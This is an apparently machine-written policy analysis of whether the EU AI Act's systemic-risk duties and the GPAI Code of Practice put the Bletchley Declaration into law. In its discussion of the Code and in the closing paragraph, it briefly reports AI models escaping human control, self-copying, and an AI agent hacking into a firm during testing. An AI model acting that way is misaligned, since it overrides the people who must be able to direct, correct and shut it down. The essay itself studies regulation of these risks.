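# The EU AI Act's Systemic-Risk Rules for General-Purpose AI as Follow-Through on the Bletchley Declaration

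## What the EU endorsed at Bletchley and what it agreed in December 2023

The Bletchley Declaration is a non-binding statement on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023, at a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. In it, they warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

The EU was then in the last weeks of negotiating its AI Act, a binding law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in April 2021. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, five weeks after the summit. The deal included duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers are the companies that develop models and place them on the EU market, and general-purpose models are those that can perform many distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The heaviest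 duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Negotiators were already discussing stricter rules for the strongest models a month before the summit opened, so the dates alone do not support reading the deal as the declaration put into law.

### The declaration

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the benefits of AI and everyday concerns such as bias and privacy, then turns to "frontier" AI. It defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrow systems, built for a specific purpose, whose capabilities could cause harm. The governments attached no number or list of models to the term, so nobody could use it to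 decide whether a particular model qualified.

The Bletchley Declaration warns that people might misuse a model on purpose, or that there might be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the possibility that frontier systems would amplify disinformation. They thought these risks arose partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

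Under the agenda that follows, governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies" to ensure safety in light of them. Those policies would include more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and more expertise in the public sector. The governments also promised to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

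The word "respective" means that each government was to make its own policy, and the approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The governments use firmer language about companies, stating that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, including through testing. But they only "encourage" transparency and accountability when discussing what developers should disclose about dangerous capabilities. The text contains no deadline, regulator or penalty. It recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and mentions codes of conduct as one possibility. A government could follow the declaration fully without passing a law, but a strict law would also be consistent with it, since the text allows countries to classify risks under their own legal frameworks.

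The EU and six of its member states (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) each endorsed the declaration. On 2 November a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. The chair's statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the EU, France, Germany and Italy among the participants, along with ten companies, including the French start-up Mistral AI. Within days, France, Germany, Italy and Mistral would all be important in the AI Act negotiations in Brussels.

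### Von der Leyen's speech

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke the same day and asked for considerably more than the declaration contains. Her prepared text, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), drew lessons from older technologies. She said the history of nuclear physics showed the need for independent scientists who are free to call out dangers. She also said that aviation became safe because the industry investigates every error and publishes the results, and that organisations withstand cyberattacks better when they share security alerts quickly.

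From these she derived a framework of four "pillars". The first is an independent scientific community with public funding and access to the best supercomputers, so that it can evaluate AI systems. The second is a set of internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety. The third would make it standard procedure to report and follow up every significant incident caused by errors or misuse of AI. The fourth is an international system of alerts "fed by trusted flaggers". EU law already used that term for expert bodies whose reports of illegal content must be given priority by online platforms.

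The declaration does not mention incident reporting or alerts, both of which Ursula von der Leyen called for. It also does not include her demand for "binding principled rules" and for public authorities with powers to intervene as a "backstop to self regulation". She argued that a developer's responsibility should grow with the capability and risks of its model.

Legislators negotiating the AI Act were already discussing a European AI Office, and she suggested that it could oversee the most advanced models "in the logic of the 4-pillar framework". It would work with scientists, help develop testing standards, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She said it should also have a "global vocation" and cooperate with the new British and American safety institutes.

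This is the Commission's most direct statement linking the summit to the Act, but the link is weaker than it looks. The pillars were von der Leyen's own, and she spoke about the Office mostly in the conditional. She also presented the Act as the answer to the need for guardrails ("That is why we proposed an AI act"), although the Commission had written its 2021 proposal with other concerns in mind. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) points out that the proposal contained no provisions on general-purpose models.

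### From the October trilogues to the deal

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. A system that sorted job applicants, for example, would face strict requirements whatever model it was built on. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal, traces how lawmakers moved away from that design. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, and extended some requirements to general-purpose systems in high-risk uses. The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it called for every provider of a "foundation model", then the usual term for a large model that others build on, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, with the help of independent experts.

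Parliament and Council then had to settle a common text in trilogues, the closed meetings in which they negotiate an EU law with the Commission's help. At the trilogues of 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission orally proposed "a two-tier compromise solution". Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays a press account of the two tiers. All foundation models would have to follow good practice, such as documentation and testing, and those with significant impact would face further obligations, possibly including outside audits. Nobody had yet decided where to draw the line between the tiers, though one source thought it might be based on size.

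Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, circulated a paper on 17 October to prepare for the trilogue of 24 October. Euractiv saw the paper, and the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement against the plan, records much of its content. Spain proposed transparency rules for all foundation models, extra requirements for "very capable" ones, and a third set of rules for systems with very many users. It would identify very capable models by the computing power used to train them. Vetted outsiders would attack the most capable models to find their weaknesses, an arrangement the Forum compared to "trusted flaggers". The Forum objected that computing power is unrelated to the risk a model poses.

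A week before the summit, the negotiators were considering a separate regime for the most capable models, a compute criterion and outside testing. Kohn and van Neerven report that after the meeting of 24 October an agreement on tiers seemed close, and that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. On 5 November, three days after the summit, Spain proposed a draft under which providers of the most powerful models would register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The remaining dispute was over who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

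The talks then broke down. Kohn and van Neerven write that at a Council working group meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early. (Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November.) All three governments had endorsed the declaration little more than a week earlier. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change to pressure from national AI companies, above all Mistral and the German firm Aleph Alpha, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese rivals.

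In a joint paper on 18 November, the three governments held that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself" (quoted in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). They asked for a code of conduct, initially without sanctions. The idea became known as "mandatory self-regulation", a name that came from Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

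The three countries' position was in real tension with the account of risk they had endorsed at Bletchley, which traced catastrophic harm to the capabilities of the models. It hardly conflicted with the declaration on policy, because the declaration leaves room for codes of conduct and asks for no law. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) even treated the episode as an example of Bletchley's light-touch approach carrying over into the EU talks. It also noted that the three countries could form a blocking minority in the Council, so the other negotiators could not simply outvote them.

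On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise. It kept the tiers but softened the duties, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and proposed to measure systemic risk at first by computing power. Codes of practice would supply the detail, and the text did not mention sanctions. Negotiators discussed the compromise on 21 November and made it the new basis for negotiation, though they did not agree on it. The Council of the European Union (2023) recommended the approach in a note to the delegations as having "only very limited obligations" and two numerical criteria, training compute and the number of business users. On 1 December Stanford CRFM, a research centre on foundation models, described the Council as still divided.

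By 6 December the negotiators had a fuller text, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). It defined a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that equal or surpass those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk also had to affect the internal market significantly because of its reach, have actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale to products built on the model. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) later gave plainer examples, such as lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. The December text also set a compute threshold. The law would presume that a model had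 high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps used to measure computation.

The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the next day that the compromise kept the tiers and the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk would have binding duties to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted also remained, as a way to show compliance with those duties.

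The tiers came before Bletchley, so governments cannot have legislated simply because the summit alarmed them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea of a compute threshold to separate proposals by AI governance researchers, including a July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 FLOP, and reports that negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. The declaration also did not bind its endorsers, as the events of 9 November showed.

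Bletchley may still have had a more modest influence. Von der Leyen had called for binding rules in front of other world leaders, and it would have been awkward for the Commission to drop them two weeks later. The Commission's conduct on 19 November fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with its having proposed the tiers itself in October. Bletchley was also not the only outside pressure, since in the same few weeks President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers. The drafting provides better evidence. In the text of 6 December, a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) repeats the declaration's phrase about control and "alignment with human intent" and credits it to unnamed "international approaches".

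### What the Commission said afterwards

The Commission had an obvious occasion to link the Act to the Bletchley Declaration when the deal was done, but did not take it. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, celebrated the end of a 37-hour session on the night of 8 December. He described a two-tier approach to large models and contrasted the Act's enforcement with "the many voluntary frameworks around the world". He named none of those frameworks, though Bletchley would belong among them.

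The European Commission's press release of 9 December, *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, announced the AI Office and a scientific panel of independent experts that would issue alerts on systemic risks. Both recall von der Leyen's speech at Bletchley five weeks before. For international context, however, the press release cites the G7's Hiroshima process, through which G7 leaders had "just recently" agreed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It does not mention the Bletchley summit, and neither does von der Leyen's own statement of that day (European Commission, 2023), which has the same passage on Hiroshima. The Commission gave no reason for the choice. One reason may be that a code addressed to developers was closer to the Act's codes of practice than a declaration among governments was.

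The more detailed documents followed the same pattern. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers updated on 12 December, explains that the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It justifies the extra duties on the ground that the capabilities of such models are "not yet well enough understood", which was also the reasoning of the governments at Bletchley. But its section on international cooperation lists the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe and does not mention the summit.

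The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) followed six weeks later. One of the Commission's reasons for creating the Office was to help implement international principles such as the G7 code. It also wanted the Office to work with scientists, play a key role in investigations and testing, and "have a global vocation". Von der Leyen had used that last phrase at Bletchley and outlined matching tasks there, but the decision does not mention the summit.

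Other texts from the following months come closer to showing that the EU connected the rules to Bletchley, but none does. On 21 May 2024 the EU and ten countries endorsed a declaration at a second summit, in Seoul, that expressly builds on the work done at Bletchley (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024), but this only connects one summit text to another. Fox News (2024) connected the AI Office to Bletchley, describing the coordination of policy between governments as a key point of the agreement there, but the outlet drew that connection itself. No Commission speech, press release or questions and answers from December 2023 to May 2024 has come to light that presents the rules for general-purpose models as follow-through on the declaration. The argument that they are follow-through therefore has to rest on von der Leyen's speech and on the wording and content of the Act.

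## The case that the Act turned the declaration into law

The strongest case is that EU lawmakers adopted the declaration's account of the danger, in one place word for word, and then legally required companies to do things that the governments at Bletchley had only encouraged. The EU also later built much of what von der Leyen had asked for at the summit.

### The shared wording

The best evidence is in Recital 110, which explains what the Act means by systemic risk. It says that "international approaches" had identified a need to watch for deliberate misuse and for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The UK Government's text of the declaration contains the same ten-word phrase, preceded by a matching mention of misuse. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have written such a long, awkward phrase independently. Holistic AI's *Recital 110*, a compliance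 firm's copy of the official text, confirms that the phrase is still in the law.

A weaker parallel appears in Article 3(64), which defines the "high-impact capabilities" that give a model systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition as covering capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the declaration uses the same phrase to define frontier models. The phrase is common, so the shared wording alone proves little, but both definitions compare a model with the best ones of the moment, so the bar rises as the technology improves. The declaration also covers narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, which the Act's definition leaves out.

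The subjects overlap too. Lawmakers put the declaration's main concerns (cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation) into Recital 110 in more detail, including lower barriers to developing weapons and the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. The recital doesn't use the word "catastrophic", but it ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

None of this shows that Bletchley was the only source. Lawmakers wrote "approaches" in the plural and named none. The recital also lists two risks that the declaration doesn't mention, a chain reaction and models that copy themselves. Both are in the code of conduct for developers that the G7 published two days before the summit.

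A recital also creates no duty. Courts can use it to interpret the articles, but no regulator can fine a company for breaching it. The declaration's concerns became law only if they appear in the articles themselves.

### The duties in Article 55

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out four additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

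Providers must evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. *Recital 114* explains that providers should do this especially before first releasing a model, with internal or independent testers as appropriate. Of the four duties, this is the closest to the declaration, which names testing and evaluation as ways for developers to meet their responsibility for safety.

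Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", whether these come from a model's development, release or use. At Bletchley, governments had encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". The Act makes the mitigation itself compulsory, both for models that a company gives away and for those it sells. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that providers may need to deal with the risks before an open-source release, because other people can more easily remove the safeguards afterwards. The Commission also expects its discussions with providers to start early in a model's development.

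Third, providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Finally, providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, such as theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

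The declaration has no counterpart to either of these last requirements. It treats cybersecurity as a field in which AI might do harm and does not discuss protecting the models themselves. This is a weak objection to the case, because the declaration leaves governments free to do more than it mentions.

### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 is short and does not define a good evaluation or set the point at which a risk becomes too great. That detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped lead the work on its safety and security chapter.

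A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety and security framework that describes how it will assess and reduce risks, who is responsible, and what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The company has to complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It then reviews the framework at least once a year.

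Before the summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged companies to publish their safety policies so that others could learn from them. The British government did not make the comparison with the Code, but the two documents have much the same purpose. The main difference is that a signatory to the Code has to show its framework to a regulator.

The company next identifies the risks of the particular model. It looks for any that might affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must always include four:

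- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it much easier to develop or use such weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

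Recital 110 had a practical effect through this list. Samwald and colleagues write that they took into account "international approaches" under that recital, which contains the declaration's phrase. They also give "misalignment with human intent or values" as one possible source of loss of control. They do not name Bletchley in explaining their choice, so the link depends on reading the three documents together. It is still fairly direct, because a concern from the declaration entered a non-binding recital, which experts then used to decide what companies should always assess.

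For each risk, the company gathers evidence and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its model evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing, since a fixed set of questions could miss unexpected behaviour. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, which fits the declaration's concern about poorly understood capabilities.

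The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin because tests may miss some of what the model can do and safeguards may fail. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take whatever steps are necessary, which may include withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, and then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The declaration sets no point at which a company must stop. But under the Act each company sets its own tiers, which it must justify to the AI Office.

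Outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. If none took part in the evaluations, the company must show that one of two exceptions in the Code applies. After release, it must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

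The company should send the AI Office a report on all of this by the time the model reaches the market. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would no longer be true. It includes all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently. It normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim one. Companies do not have to wait for the Office's approval before releasing a model, and the public sees at most a summary of the report.

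### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. Many signatories are small firms, and the safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so its reach is smaller than the total of 28 suggests.

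Still, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code, which spells out how to comply with binding rules, even though they reportedly lobbied against such rules in 2023.

Signing the Code of Practice has limited legal effect. Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only a provider that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume it complies with the duties the standard covers. The European Commission states in its questions and answers that signatories to the Code get no such presumption, and Samwald and colleagues write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

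Signing the Code has advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office may take a company's adherence into account when monitoring it, and may count the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A provider that refuses to sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the same four duties. The case that the Act made Bletchley's concerns binding therefore rests on Article 55, and would hold even if every company left the Code.

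### Von der Leyen's four pillars

Von der Leyen set out her four pillars before negotiators had finished the Act's text, so she could not match them to particular articles. But most of the pillars have a recognisable counterpart in the final Act.

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the AI Office, is the nearest equivalent to the independent scientific community she wanted. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that members may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers or take instructions from anyone. They can help develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations themselves. If a third of them agree, they can ask the Commission to demand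 information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

A panel of advisers is much smaller than the publicly funded community with supercomputers that von der Leyen had described. The Code's protections for outside evaluators come closer to her wish for scientists "free to call out those risks", but they apply only to companies that sign it.

Article 55 made von der Leyen's demand for incident reporting a binding duty, and the Code adds deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure after learning that its model was involved. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Von der Leyen's example was aviation, where investigators publish what they find, but the Act requires the AI Office to treat the information it receives as confidential. Other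 developers may therefore learn much less from an accident than airlines do.

The pillar on internationally accepted testing depends on cooperation outside the Act. The Commission was a founding member of a network of AI safety institutes and similar public bodies, which began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced their work to an agreement at the Seoul summit, the successor to Bletchley. When the network published a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, the AI Office was one of three members that had run the cybersecurity part, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports. (Agents are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own.)

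The UK government announced that the members have since renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. They are still working out what good testing looks like, as reflected in the title of a later account of their work, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Their findings can nevertheless affect what companies do in Europe, because signatories to the Code must consider relevant information from the network if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose.

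The EU has built the "international system of alerts" pillar only within its own borders. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Scientific Panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel decides by simple majority and must give reasons. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. *Recital 113*, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls this "a system of qualified alerts", which is close to von der Leyen's wording but omits "international". Only the panel can issue these alerts, and only to the AI Office, so a safety institute in London or Tokyo has no equivalent power under the Act.

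### How supporters and the Commission explain the rules

People who welcome the rules tend to defend them on their merits, not as the fulfilment of Bletchley. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. It thought the chapter might also indicate the norms that will shape expectations elsewhere. CSET used "frontier" for companies that the Act calls providers of models with systemic risk, which suggests that it saw the two categories as much the same, but it did not compare the Code with the declaration.

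Von der Leyen came closer to linking the two in February 2025, at the third AI summit, in Paris. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she credited past summits with "laying the groundwork for AI safety". Later in the speech she said that AI has to be safe and that the AI Act's purpose is to provide "one single set of safety rules" for the EU. A supporter can reasonably infer that the summits and the Act belong to the same effort. But she did not say that one led to the other, and she contrasted the single set of rules with "27 different national regulations", which is an argument about the European market as much as about safety. She also promised to cut red tape.

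Her speech does not mention Bletchley. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025) mentions it only as one of the earlier summits that the Paris meeting would build on.

The Commission has been more specific about the dangers. When it published the Code in July 2025, its press release gave as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons and "risks related to loss of control over the model" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules, the Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which lists the Code's four risks along with threats to fundamental rights. It also says the rules address dangers that had recently drawn public attention, including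 "AI acting outside human control".

That is the declaration's concern about control in plainer language, although the Commission again did not mention the summit. The Scientific Panel has also taken up this concern. Its experts held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. They also discussed how well humans can still monitor such models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

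## The cases that the Act falls short, neglects rights or goes too far

Safety-minded critics find the EU's rules too weak for the danger, rights groups find them too narrow, and parts of industry find them a burden on innovation. The critics discussed here judge the rules by the text of the Act, by the standards of other dangerous industries, or by their effect on competition with American and Chinese firms, not by the Bletchley Declaration. A complaint can therefore be right about the Act without showing that the EU fell short of what it endorsed at Bletchley.

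### Companies as their own judges

Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Germany, responded to the deal two days later in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). He called the minimum standards for all general-purpose models "extremely toothless" because they covered little besides transparency and copyright. He thought the extra duties for models with systemic risk were "fairly comprehensive and good", but objected that the compute threshold would let too many models escape them. He also wanted outsiders to take part in adversarial testing so that the results would be unbiased, and vetted researchers to have a right of access to models, since a company's findings need outside verification like any other research.

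The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London and Brussels, had argued for a stricter system shortly before the summit in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023). The paper compared foundation models with the highest-risk class of medical devices in the United States. It proposed that third parties should assess each model before release and that the developer should have to prove the model was safe. It argued that audits by companies themselves, or by contractors they pay, had consistently proved worse than audits by accredited third parties or governments. In the survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, also thought that independent audits before release would be effective.

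The EU did not go that far, and the Code of Practice leaves companies to set their own risk tiers. Lawmakers also put no number on acceptable risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) contrasts this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour.

Critics also objected that the Code became weaker as the independent experts revised it. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, names the Bletchley Declaration among the international approaches they reviewed. This is the most explicit link between the declaration and the Code, although the draft lists it alongside the G7's code of conduct and other texts and gives most weight to the Act itself.

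The final text drops the first draft's reference to outsiders authorising a release. Under Sub-Measure 14.3 of that draft, a company would have set out when its decisions "will have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. In Measure 1.1 of the final text of July 2025, Samwald and colleagues ask for a description of "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input influences the decision, so a company can comply by writing that outsiders have no influence. The loss is smaller than it looks, because even under the first draft each company would have decided for itself which decisions needed authorisation.

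The experts also loosened other provisions. They had planned performance indicators to show whether a company had met its commitments, but dropped them in favour of sharper reporting commitments by the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

They also narrowed the commitment to publish. The first draft committed companies to publishing their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions where necessary, but the third required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that this made non-disclosure the default. This change matters most by the standard of Bletchley, because governments there had specifically encouraged such openness.

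Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the safeguards in the third draft of the Code were "considerably diluted" since the first, with a narrower range of risks and apparently weaker protection for whistleblowers. She also thought that the Code mostly collected companies' existing safety practices and voluntary international commitments that they should already be keeping, so it would help with compliance without requiring much more of them. This is a fair criticism of the Code's ambition, but the overlap with earlier commitments counts partly in its favour as follow-through, because companies that once made such promises voluntarily now have to explain to a regulator how they manage the same risks.

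Some revisions made the Code stricter. The first draft allowed a company that had reached its own stopping point to continue if it presented a suitable cost-benefit analysis. Measure 4.2 of the final text has no such exception.

The provisions on outside testing also became firmer, even though the think tank interface (2025) described mandatory assessment before release as "fiercely contested" that March. The first draft called for "sufficient" independent testing but left open when it would be appropriate. The final text requires it unless the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe, or the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. Marcus had welcomed a similar change in the third draft, which she thought made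 it harder for providers to exempt themselves.

There was little agreement on what limits would be better than the ones companies set themselves. In the first draft, the experts asked whether any standard or consensus on risk tiers was forming, so a number fixed in law at that point would have been largely a guess. This explains why lawmakers left the limits to companies, but it gives no assurance that companies set them well.

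The Act's supervised self-assessment is consistent with the policies that governments described at Bletchley, which placed a strong responsibility for safety on developers and did not call for licences or an outside veto. But the governments also warned that models could cause catastrophic harm and that nobody fully understands what these models can do. If so, a developer's own judgement that the risk is acceptable offers weak protection.

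### Discrimination, privacy and other rights

Rights groups are more concerned with which risks companies have to assess. The first draft of the Code made six compulsory: versions of the four in the final Code, the automation of AI research, and large-scale illegal discrimination. CDT (2024) wanted a broader definition of discrimination. It argued that "large-scale" might lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and that "illegal" was too narrow because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to the new technology.

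As Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* points out, the experts instead moved discrimination to a list of optional risks in the third draft, alongside threats to privacy and freedom of expression, and child sexual abuse material. Automated AI research also lost its separate entry, but the final text keeps it as a possible source of loss of control.

The final Code keeps separate processes for two groups of risks. Every signatory must assess the four risks on the compulsory list. For other risks, Samwald and colleagues require the company to list possible risks, using examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and then decide which meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. The company makes that judgement itself and describes the process to the AI Office.

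If a company concludes that bias in its model is not a systemic risk, the Code does not oblige it to estimate the harm, set a limit or bring in outside testers. If it concludes that bias is a systemic risk, it must set a limit, but it may use something other than measurable tiers when tiers are unsuitable. For the four compulsory risks, it must use measurable tiers.

In response to the third draft, CDT argued against this kind of screening by pointing to the Act itself, whose definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and whose Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The dispute is over what makes a risk "specific to" advanced capabilities. CDT understood the drafters to mean that a harm qualifies only if it results directly from those capabilities. It replied that a widely used model can amplify an old harm through scale alone, because many products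 inherit its flaws. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against it, which suggests that some forms of discrimination grow with capability.

The drafters accepted that these harms were serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, including data protection law, the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, and the Act's own chapters on AI systems. CDT found gaps in each. The Act's risk-management duties for a high-risk product, such as a tool that sorts job applicants, cover only risks that its maker can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so they may not cover a bias in the underlying model. The platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the digital markets law requires no assessment of rights.

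Another defence of the third draft was that many companies already used similar safety frameworks, which would make compliance easy. Civil society groups that had taken part in the drafting replied in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) that only one of the industry frameworks the drafters had mentioned made a meaningful attempt to address human rights.

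The drafters have the stronger position on the wording of the definition, since the Act does require a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The compulsory list also partly covers rights, because harmful manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. But the claim that other laws fill the gap is weak when the problem lies in a model that the downstream company did not train and cannot easily change.

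The disagreement began before the Code. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how Parliament tried in 2023 to make fundamental rights more central to the law, and how France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged that approach. It calls the resulting law a hybrid, which has some protections for rights but whose provisions mostly still concern product safety, standards and consumer protection.

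CDT returned to the subject in August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, one of its directors, told Euronews that the Commission "must resist the temptation" to focus its enforcement resources solely on cyber offence and loss of control. She wanted officials to cover the full range of risks and check whether companies had adequately considered risks to rights and society. Bertuzzi reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that an OpenAI agent had recently hacked into an AI firm during testing. A regulator with scarce resources might concentrate on such incidents. They are a good reason to prioritise cyber offence and loss of control, but not to ignore other risks.

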